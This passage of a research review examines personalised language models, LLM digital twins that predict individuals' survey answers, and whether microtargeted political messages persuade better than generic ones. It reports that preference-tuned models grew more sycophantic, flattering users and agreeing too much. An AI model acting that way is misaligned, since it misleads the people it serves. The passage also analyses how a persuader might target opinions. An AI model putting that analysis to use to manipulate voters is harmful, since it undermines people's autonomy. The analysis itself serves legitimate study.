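Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, put the question to the original participants. In September 2025, about two years after PRISM, 530 of them from 52 countries came back and compared four models without knowing which was which:

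- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters and no information about the user.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on all the PRISM choices together.
- The individual model was the same model after P-DPO training, with a learned block for each participant.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose system prompt described the participant, with either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary by GPT-4o.

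Each participant had four conversations, about anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each, they typed an opening message, saw replies from four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would pay for each.

| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base | Average first reply |
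|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, but pooled tuning alone achieved three quarters of the individual model's lead over the base model in ratings. Adapting to the individual added the remaining 1.46 points out of 100, a statistically significant gain. The differences in first choices and in price narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in final rankings was not significant.

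Among participants who chose one of the two tuned models after the first reply, 53% chose the individual one. In the example with direct and hedged answers, an individually tuned model would beat one that always answers directly about 66% of the time, assuming people split evenly when both answers have the same style. This suggests that real disagreements were milder than in the example, or that the learned blocks captured only part of them. Hannah Rose Kirk led this experiment, in which pooled training served people nearly as well as individual training. She also led the 2023 paper, in which she and her colleagues doubted that pooled training could serve everybody.

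Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may have done so well because people who want different things also tend to ask different questions. Someone who writes about a crisis of faith may want warmth, and someone who asks about tax law may want precision. A model can learn from pooled data to match its style to the topic, without information about who is asking. The researchers add that participants who returned to the same topics two years later would have made the pooled model look better.

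### Why the prompted model lost

Reply length explains much of why users liked a model less when it was told about them. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it, and the prompted model wrote the shortest replies. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The individual model kept a significant lead over the base model after the same adjustment, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Length cannot easily explain the small gap between the two tuned models, because their first replies were equally long on average.

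The kind of profile may matter too. Prompts with demographics alone received an average rating of 52, and prompts that added the GPT-4o summary received 59. The individual model averaged 65, which implies an average of about 59 for the base model. Prompts with the summary therefore seem to have done about as well as the base model, and giving the model only age, gender and employment status may have made its answers worse. These are only comparisons of averages, though, and the researchers describe the differences between the prompting conditions as minimal.

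These results are not strong evidence against prompting as companies use it. PRISM-X compares a carefully trained small model with prompted models that were also small by the standards of 2026. The researchers had not optimised the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models.

The individual model was also limited by its data. The PRISM participants had given an average of about 46 ratings each, all on answers of 50 words or less from 2023 models. A provider could collect far more ratings from a regular user. The age of the data was probably a smaller problem. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for an ideal AI that the participants had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

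### What the tuned models learned to do

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models gave more specific answers than the other two (+0.46). They were also more sycophantic (+0.50), meaning they flattered and agreed too much, and they behaved more like a friend and less like a tool (+0.63).

Among answers of equal length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.2 points higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for each point of friend-like behaviour. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait shifted gives a rough estimate of its contribution to the ratings. Specificity comes to about 2.2 points, sycophancy to 1.1 and friendliness to 0.7. These are correlations, so the true contributions could differ. The estimates suggest that tuning made the answers more useful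 and also made the models tell people what they wanted to hear.

The same people found it much more acceptable to be asked about their preferences than to have them inferred. Direct methods, such as collecting ratings, scored 74 out of 100 on average, while inferring preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits scored 52. An assistant's provider can ask its users, but a stranger who wants to influence people usually has to infer what they prefer.

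### Simulated users miss the individual

Many developers of personalised models test them on simulated users, as Li and colleagues did with P-DPO. Kirk and colleagues checked whether this works by having GPT-4o play each participant. They gave it the participant's demographics, description of their values and instructions for an ideal AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In a harder version, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

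Kendall's tau measured the agreement between two rankings. Four models make six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones 0 on average.

GPT-4o's rankings had an average tau of 0.22 with the participants' rankings when it read their conversations, and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. To estimate how high tau could go, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by that person's own ratings in the same session, which gave 0.57. The simulated users therefore ordered about 61% of pairs as the real person did in the first case and 56% in the second, compared with 50% by chance and about 79% when people were compared with themselves. Self-agreement was measured within a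 single session, so it does not show how consistent people are from week to week.

Across the whole sample, however, the simulated users gave almost the same overall strengths for the four models as real people did, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. GPT-4o could predict which models people in general would like, but not which one each person would like. The version that read real conversations even ranked the pooled model above the individual one. This makes simulated users a poor test of personalisation and weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues' own comparison.

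Some of the failure came from a crude bias towards the model listed first. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked that model best in 45% of trials and the one listed last best in 7%, although the order was random. Real participants wrote about abortion, Israel and Palestine, and British immigration, while the simulated ones tended to choose safe topics such as universal basic income. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and here it had much less information about each person than digital twins built from long surveys or interviews.

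### How different are people's preferences?

Whether the small gain in PRISM-X is a failure of the method depends on how much people's tastes differ, because if they differ little, there was not much to gain. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) report what looks like enormous variety. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, to rank models separately for each of 115 frequent voters. They then compared each personal ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

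The average correlation between a voter's personal ranking and the public ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, so the public ranking was almost useless for predicting a typical voter's own. The correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a method from chess that adjusts a score a little after every contest. Both figures come from the same votes, so the large gap suggests that the personal rankings are unstable.

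The 115 voters' Bradley-Terry rankings would differ a lot by chance even if their tastes were identical. The data covered 20 models, which make 190 possible pairs, but a voter could qualify with 25 votes. A model that won the only two contests in which a voter saw it would go to the top of that voter's ranking. Comparing rankings from two halves of the same person's votes would show how much of the variation reflects real differences in taste.

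Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to use people's writing style and the topics they asked about to predict their scores for the models. The errors were smaller than those from predicting the average score, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. But they chose the predictor's design by its results on the same 18 voters they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new people.

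The study's results are therefore consistent with large differences between people, but they don't show how large those differences are. PRISM-X is better evidence about what a developer can gain from these differences, because it measured what people chose when given both kinds of model.

### Preferences that change

A profile can also become outdated. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect this, using six months of generated conversations for each of 360 invented users. At some point a life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. One user likes philosophical discussion by question and answer until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. The model later has to pick which of five replies suits the user. If the preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the old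 preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so answers that looked obvious were usually wrong. Outdated preferences accounted for a fairly small part of the errors. On average, models were right on 25.1% of questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of questions about unchanged ones. When one of the four wrong answers matched an old preference, models picked it in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

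Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a sample of 200 questions. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations improved neither score. Adding a sentence to this shorter history in which the user states the new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%. The models' main difficulty was therefore inferring what a promotion or an illness implied about the person, rather than finding the facts in a long history. By contrast, a majority of three human judges who were shown the event and the old preference chose the intended answer in 87% of 60 cases.

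Retrieval lowered the score of every model the researchers tried it on. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52% to about 42% on questions about changed preferences. A search for how a user likes to get advice will not find a conversation about her promotion if advice never came up in it.

It is less certain how often this happens outside a benchmark. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate preferences related to a planned event, before it and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, at least two of the six related preferences had changed by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change is probably inconsistency in how people use such scales. Most participants were also young and worked in data annotation or AI training. The 92% of PRISM-X participants who stood by their instructions after two years had written about broader preferences,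 such as honesty and politeness in an AI, which a new job is less likely to change.

### From liking an answer to holding an opinion

Almost everything in these experiments concerns how people want a model to talk to them, but some of it may also reveal their politics. PRISM participants deliberately discussed their values and controversial subjects, so somebody who marks down every answer that favours stricter immigration rules has revealed something about their political views, and a learned block of numbers could encode that. Zhang and colleagues warn that such representations may encode political beliefs without anyone intending it, and that someone could use them to write messages aimed at a person's psychological vulnerabilities. One could test how much political information the blocks contain by trying to predict people's votes from them. PRISM-X instead measured whether people liked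 the answers more.

A persuader would also need more than a record of political tastes. If a woman who supports a wealth tax rates answers about it, she will probably rate highest an answer that agrees with her, and a model tuned on her ratings will learn to agree with her more. She may find that pleasant in an assistant, but it makes the model worse at arguing for the other side. If she has never rated anything, P-DPO treats her as the generic user and does not personalise. An outside propagandist would have this problem with most people, because they would not have those people's ratings.

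The same training objective can be used whatever the labels represent. If the training data recorded which of two messages moved a reader's opinion further, instead of which answer a user preferred, the objective would favour messages that persuade. Researchers have begun to train reward models on changes in belief, but this requires data on people's opinions before and after they read a message, which ratings of helpful answers don't provide.

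## How accurately models predict one person's answers

Someone who wants to change a voter's mind about a wealth tax would first like to know what she thinks of it. If she has never told anyone, a model can try to predict her view from other things she has said. Researchers test this with digital twins, which are models meant to answer as a specific person would, by asking the model and the real person the same new question and comparing their answers.

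### How to build a twin and score it

Much of the research uses *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025). In early 2025 they paid 2,058 US adults to answer over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They set aside the answers to 88 of these questions, taken from classic experiments on judgement and a shopping task. They then made a "twin" of each person using only a prompt, which gave a model the person's other answers as a long text, the 88 questions and an instruction to answer as that person.

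For a question with a numerical scale, the individual accuracy of the twins is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|h_i - t_i|}{\text{range}}$$

where $h_i$ is person $i$'s answer, $t_i$ is the twin's answer, and the range is the distance between the two ends of the scale. On a yes/no question, a twin scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so Toubia and colleagues asked participants the 88 questions again at least two weeks later. The second answers predicted the first with 81.72% accuracy, which is the participants' *test-retest consistency*. Dividing a twin's accuracy by this figure gives its *normalised accuracy*, which is 1 when the twin predicts people's answers as well as their own later answers do.

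A third measure is the correlation across people on a single question:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

It is positive if people who give higher answers tend to have twins who give higher answers, and zero if the two are unrelated.

A prediction method can score well on accuracy and poorly on correlation, or the reverse. Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and three methods predict their answers.

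| | Answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five people | 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | – | – |
| Twins | 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.867 | 0 |
| The same guess for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.933 | Undefined |
| Twins that are always two points too high | 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 | 0.667 | 1 |

The first set of twins is off by 0.8 points on average. Dividing that by the range of 6 gives an error of 0.133, or an accuracy of 0.867. Yet these twins contain no information about who scored higher than whom. Guessing 4 for everybody is even more accurate, because most people answered near the middle.

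For personalisation, correlation across people is the more relevant measure, but a persuader also needs the predicted answers to be at the right level. If digital twins always overstated support for a tax by two points, they would rank people perfectly, but a persuader relying on them would mistake some opponents for supporters.

### Good results on familiar questions

In Toubia and colleagues' best-known result, digital twins built with GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's answers with 71.72% accuracy, or about 88% after normalising for how consistently people repeated their own answers. Random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% after normalisation, so the twins covered a little over half of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency.

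Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 US adults from interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a US survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family, twice, two weeks apart. In the first analysis, GPT-4o predicted their answers with a normalised accuracy of 0.83 from interviews and 0.86 from interviews and survey answers together, compared with 0.74 from demographics alone, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities*.

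Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from autumn 2026. They counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the option the person had chosen. When the prompt included survey answers, they removed the question being predicted. The last column below divides each figure by people's consistency in their own answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Normalised |
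|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone, without a model | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics gave the model almost no advantage over guessing the most popular answer for everyone, but the interview added nine points. In this case the model did use information about individuals, so the 2023 claim that models cannot represent people's preferences looks too strong.

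Some of this success came from looking up answers, since the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after the researchers had removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. For about four in ten, the interviews contained indirect evidence. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. With a random 80% of the interview deleted, Opus 5.5 still matched 67.1% of answers. A chatbot could collect as much material as the remaining 20% in under half an hour of conversation. The Facebook posts that Di Cursi and colleagues used to infer personality contained far less.

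The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games for real stakes. In one, they chose how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5's predictions were off by an average of 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

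Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, after designing the study and collecting the data. The researchers have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot build the same twins and check them.

### A harder test with new questions

Toubia and many of his colleagues at Columbia University then gave their own digital twins a harder test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new preregistered studies of 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person, using their full profile, only 14 demographic facts, or no information about them.

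| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guessing, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full profile was no more accurate than demographics, as the difference of 0.002 was well within chance. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is low. If answers follow a bell curve, this means the twins put a random pair of people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics and 50% for a coin toss. The simulated users in PRISM-X ranked chatbots about as badly. The correlation without any information about the person is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which the model could react to.

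Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. If two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4, twins built from demographics might both answer 3. Twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but in the right order. The full profiles would help a message writer who needs to know which of the two people is more worried, but not one who needs to know whether either is worried at all.

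The low scores could mean that GPT-4.1 failed to use the information in the profiles, or that the profiles contained little useful information. To find out, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, separately on each outcome that had enough participants. XGBoost had a big advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the same question it had to predict. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Most of what made people answer differently was therefore missing from their profiles, or present in a form that neither method could use. The twins matched an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, so they could replace a small pilot survey. However, their correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

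### Five ways in which twins go wrong

Peng and colleagues sort the errors into five distortions. In the first, *insufficient individuation*, twins stay too close to the answers the model gives without any profile. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Toubia and colleagues had found an extreme example, in which every twin chose the safer of two lotteries while the real people were split.

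*Stereotyping* means that twins rely too much on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of full-profile twins differed by 0.132 on average from those of demographics-only twins, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. For example, the twin of a conservative churchgoer who supports legal abortion might answer that she opposes it, even if much of her profile suggests that she often disagrees with her church.

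These two findings are weaker evidence of a defect than they seem. When a profile reveals little about an answer, the guess with the smallest expected error is near the average for similar people, so even an ideal forecaster's guesses would vary less than people's answers. Real answers also contain random variation that two runs of the same model do not share. The XGBoost result suggests that profiles often revealed little about people's answers in the 19 studies.

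*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

The fourth distortion is *ideological bias*. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than real people were, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. In the Twin-2K-500 data, about 45% of the participants supported more deportations, but 74% of their twins opposed them. A campaign that used these twins to decide whom to persuade about immigration would have mistaken many supporters for opponents.

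*Hyper-rationality* means that twins know more and make fewer mistakes than people. Toubia and colleagues described to people and twins a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Twins like these would be a poor guide for anyone hoping to exploit people's biases. The twins can also reproduce a bias for the wrong reason. They strongly favoured the default option in a famous experiment, which was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed one.

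Some of the distortions shrink with better inputs and a newer model. When Park and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only demographics, 75% of its answers matched those it gave with no information, and 61% matched the real person's. With the interview and survey answers, 64% matched the no-information answers and 73% matched the person's. The answers also varied almost as much as people's, and the political lean nearly vanished. The gap in accuracy between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, about the size of the gap in people's own consistency. But the extra information did not reduce the model's hyper-rationality in the money games.

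### Why the results look so different

Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. A normalised accuracy of 0.86 sounds much better than a gain of 0.002 over demographics partly because the first figure includes everything a model gets right without information about the person.

The correlations also measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas they calculated them across people for each question. A model can achieve a high correlation across questions through knowledge about people in general. Almost everyone rates honesty above cruelty, so the answers of a model that does the same will correlate well with almost anyone's. In a later analysis by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions of the big five personality traits from interviews had a correlation of 0.77 across the five traits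 of each person, but only 0.48 across people on each trait.

Zhang and Ma (2026) found the same pattern in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, which tested six models on the questions that Toubia and colleagues had set aside. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

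The studies still differ, because Park and colleagues' twins also predicted differences between people well. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.51 for GPT-4o with interviews and 0.64 for Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers. These figures estimate the correlation between the opinions underlying the answers, which tends to be somewhat higher than an ordinary correlation, but that cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.51 and Peng and colleagues' 0.197. The choice of model cannot explain it either, since GPT-4o is older than the GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues used.

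The most likely explanation is how closely the questions resembled the information already collected about each person. Park and colleagues asked people about their lives and their views on society, then predicted their answers to a survey on much the same subjects. Peng and colleagues used personality tests and economic puzzles to predict reactions to new situations in 19 unrelated studies. A persuader's task can resemble either. Predicting a woman's view on a wealth tax from her views on welfare and inequality should be fairly easy, but predicting her reaction to a paragraph she has never seen is more like the 19 studies.

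Zhang and Ma's results on personality also support this explanation. When they gave models only a person's answers to questions closely related to the big five traits, the twins did almost as well as with the full profile, and much better than with demographics. They also tested *psychometric comparability*, which means that the twins' answers measure the same thing as people's answers. In a standard personality questionnaire, each question should reflect its trait about equally strongly in both groups. The twins failed this test in every comparison, and more than half of the questions differed. A twin's high score for openness may therefore not mean quite the same thing as a person's.

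### Twins from data that already exist

Few people will sit through a two-hour interview, so Kinzinger and Hartmann built digital twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984 and was never meant for this purpose. They gave three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and had the models predict each person's answers to another 183 questions. All three models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

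With a full profile, Gemma 4 reached an accuracy of 0.788 in the best of 60 combinations of model and method, up from 0.748 with only demographics. In another combination, a full profile raised Qwen 3's correlation across people from 0.299 to 0.590. These gains were far larger than those in the 19 studies. Without any information about the person, Qwen 3's accuracy was about 0.65.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel contains more information about individuals than the Twin-2K-500 profiles. The choice of questions may matter just as much. They drew the questions at random from the same survey as their profiles, and only about 7 of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics like work, migration, housing and income, where one fact about a person often limits the others. For example, someone who receives a pension is unlikely to report a long commute.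 Such predictions could help a lender or a furniture shop, but they are weaker evidence that a model can predict opinions.

The researchers compare the panel to the customer records that companies hold. Although nobody collected the panel data to build twins, the participants had answered hundreds of direct questions about themselves, whereas a loyalty card records only what somebody bought. The twins were also less accurate when the answers were summarised in prose than when they were quoted in full. One woman had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of several options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, which omits how strongly she disagreed.

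### Do newer models make better twins?

Newer models do better on familiar questions. In an early check on 100 people, GPT-4o, using the interviews, matched about 64% of General Social Survey answers, and Opus 5.5 later matched 69.4% across the whole sample. Predictions for the money games did not improve, with an average error of 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for Opus 5.5.

Results on other questions have barely changed. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.232. Zhang and Ma's six models scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the tasks where GPT-4.1-mini had scored 71.72%. The newest DeepSeek model they tested, V4-Flash, was slightly less accurate than two of its predecessors, but at the group level it reproduced 11 of 16 classic experimental effects, compared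 with 7 for each of the older two.

Opus 5.5 came out after the 19-study test, so a model of its generation, given a good interview, might do better on new questions. The limit XGBoost reached suggests that better information would help more than a better model.

### Average effects and individual people

A twin can predict what an experiment will do to people on average and still reveal nothing about any one of them. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether researchers could replace some of their participants with twins. They rebuilt 12 two-group experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data and GPT-4.1-mini's predictions. In each experiment, they subtracted the group's average from everyone's answer before calculating the correlation:

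$$\rho_T = \text{Corr}\big(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T],\; \hat Y - \mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid T]\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the person's answer, $\hat Y$ is the twin's and $T$ is the group. The subtraction removes any credit for predicting the average effect, so the result reflects only whether the twin predicts who in a group will answer above or below the average.

The median correlation was 0.028. In one of the experiments, people became more willing to gamble when a choice was described in terms of losses instead of gains. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect quite well. But within each group, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was 0.003.

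Even an unlimited number of twins can remove at most about $\rho_T^2$ of the statistical uncertainty. In the best of the 12 experiments, the correlation $\rho_T$ was 0.26, so twins could remove less than 7%. That is too little to make up for the missing participants in a study that recruited only 90% of its target.

Wang and colleagues then tested twins on how Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side rates them. This subject should suit twins better because a person's party is directly relevant. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, and from 0.017 with an older version of Llama to 0.111 with a newer one. It fell from 0.195 to 0.187 between the older and newer versions of Qwen. All three newer models were closer to the human averages than their predecessors were.

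A persuader could use accurate predictions of average effects to pick the best generic message. Personalisation also requires predicting which people will react differently from the rest, and there is a little direct evidence on this. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o twins to repeat five published experiments, they checked for 30 differences in how strongly subgroups reacted. The twins showed nine, seven of which did not exist among the real participants.

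## Why knowing a person's preferences may not reveal what will persuade them

Suppose two women both rate a wealth tax at 30 out of 100. One opposes it because she expects rich people to move abroad, and the other because she thinks the government would waste the money. Evidence that few rich people leave might raise the first woman's rating by ten points and leave the second's unchanged. A digital twin that predicted both ratings perfectly would not help a persuader tell the two apart. People with opposite opinions can also respond in the same way. A supporter and an opponent of the tax may each move up by three points after reading the same article, which gives a persuader no reason to send them different ones.

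So a persuader has to predict a change of opinion, which is harder to learn about than the opinion itself. For a message $m$ and people with features $x$, the effect is

$$t(m,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(m) - Y(0) \mid x\,\big]$$

where $Y(m)$ is the opinion a person would hold after reading the message, $Y(0)$ is the opinion she would hold without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over people with those features. Nobody can observe both opinions in the same person at the same time. A survey or a chat history may well contain her view of the tax, but it cannot contain her reaction to an argument she has never read. Researchers have to estimate that reaction from randomised experiments on similar people.

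### When matching pays

If a sender knew every one of these effects, the personalisation gain would be

$$G^{*} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_m t(m,x)\Big] - \max_m \mathbb{E}_x\big[t(m,x)\big]$$

The first term picks the best message for each person and then averages the effects. The second averages each message's effect over everybody and then picks the best message. Take two groups of equal size and two messages, with effects in points on a 100-point scale:

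| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Message B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| The better message for each group | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Either message alone moves people by 5 points on average, and perfect matching moves them by 6.5, so the gain is 1.5. A real sender has to guess who belongs to which group. If the guesses are right with probability $p$ in both groups, the average effect is

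$$6.5p + 3.5(1-p) = 3.5 + 3p$$

Guessing at chance gives 5 points, the same as sending everyone one message. Guessing right 70% of the time gives 5.6, a gain of only 0.6 out of a possible 1.5, because each wrong match lowers the score as much as a right one raises it.

The gain from matching messages to groups shrinks when each message affects both groups about equally. If A moved the groups by 5.2 and 4.8 points and B moved them by 4.8 and 5.2, perfect matching would add only 0.2 points. There can also be no gain when the groups respond very differently. If A moves them by 8 and 4 points and B by 6 and 2, group 1 is much easier to persuade, but matching adds nothing because A is the better message for both groups.

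It helps to split each effect into four parts:

$$t(m,x) = \mu + a_m + b_x + c_{m,x}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect of all messages on all groups, $a_m$ is how much better or worse than average a message is, $b_x$ is how much easier or harder than average a group is to persuade, and $c_{m,x}$ is the fit between the message and the group. A campaign can use $b_x$ to decide whom to contact and $a_m$ to decide which message to print, but only $c_{m,x}$ can give it a reason to send different people different messages. In the table, the fit adds or subtracts 1.5 points, and the messages are equally good on average.

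The gain from matching shrinks when one message is better overall. With two equal groups and two messages, the gain is $|c| - |a|$, or zero if $|a|$ is larger. Suppose A is improved and now moves the groups by 7 and 5 points, while B moves them by 2 and 6. Perfect matching still averages 6.5, but A alone now averages 6. Matching that is right 70% of the time averages only 5.6, so the sender would do better to give everyone A. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging* (Behl and Zarbock, 2025) reports a German experiment with 271 people in which bad matches seem to have reduced persuasion. Messages that GPT-4o fitted to the opposite of the reader's profile won less agreement than untargeted ones.

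### Do different groups need different messages?

Drawing on many randomised experiments, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that information moves different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, even if their initial views are far apart. Arguments for immigration, for example, make both its supporters and its opponents slightly more favourable to it. A typical article or video shifts opinion by about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of that shift remains after ten days.

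In one of the experiments, people read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. The article raised support among online workers by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats, and among policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, by 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock's main point is that the article did not backfire with Democrats. But Republican online workers moved about twice as far as Democratic ones, and given the standard errors (0.20 and 0.15), the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

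Coppock calls these differences mild. They might matter for personalisation, but one article is not enough to tell. Republicans may have been easier to persuade about a flat tax, whatever the argument. Showing a gain from matching would require a second article that persuaded Democrats more than Paul's did.

Campaign ads also seem to affect different people about equally. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, some participants watched current campaign ads and others watched an ad for car insurance. The 49 campaign ads moved candidate ratings by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents did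 not differ by more than chance could explain.

But that last comparison averages over many ads, so it could miss a benefit from matching. In the table above, group 1 moves by an average of 4.5 points across the two messages and group 2 by 5.5. The groups look nearly the same if you compare only those averages, although each has a different best message. Coppock's book is more relevant because it compares how groups responded to each message.

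Predicting which message works best on average is already difficult. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ads would work. If experts cannot reliably tell which ad works better on the whole public, they probably cannot tell which works better on one voter from her profile alone.

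Coppock's claim excludes *group cues*, which are messages about who supports a policy. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, so the best message does depend on the reader. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asked how many real political messages arrive without such cues. If most of them contain one, Coppock's results cover a fairly small part of politics. But to exploit group cues, a campaign would need to know little more than each reader's party.

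Diana Mutz, another of the critics, suggested that even plain information might affect people differently because some may already know it, or because it may concern an aspect of the policy that only some care about. A list of someone's preferences usually wouldn't show what they already know or which aspects they care about. The first woman in the opening example might already have read that few rich people leave, and found it unconvincing.

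### A test of microtargeting

For *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues recruited more than 23,000 people through an online survey platform in 2022. Some read only basic information about a policy, either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or universal basic income, while others watched one of many video ads about it. The researchers trained a statistical model on the results to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person, then used the predictions to choose ads.

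In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw no ad, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad the model picked for them using one to four of their characteristics. The difference between the last two groups is the gain from personalisation.

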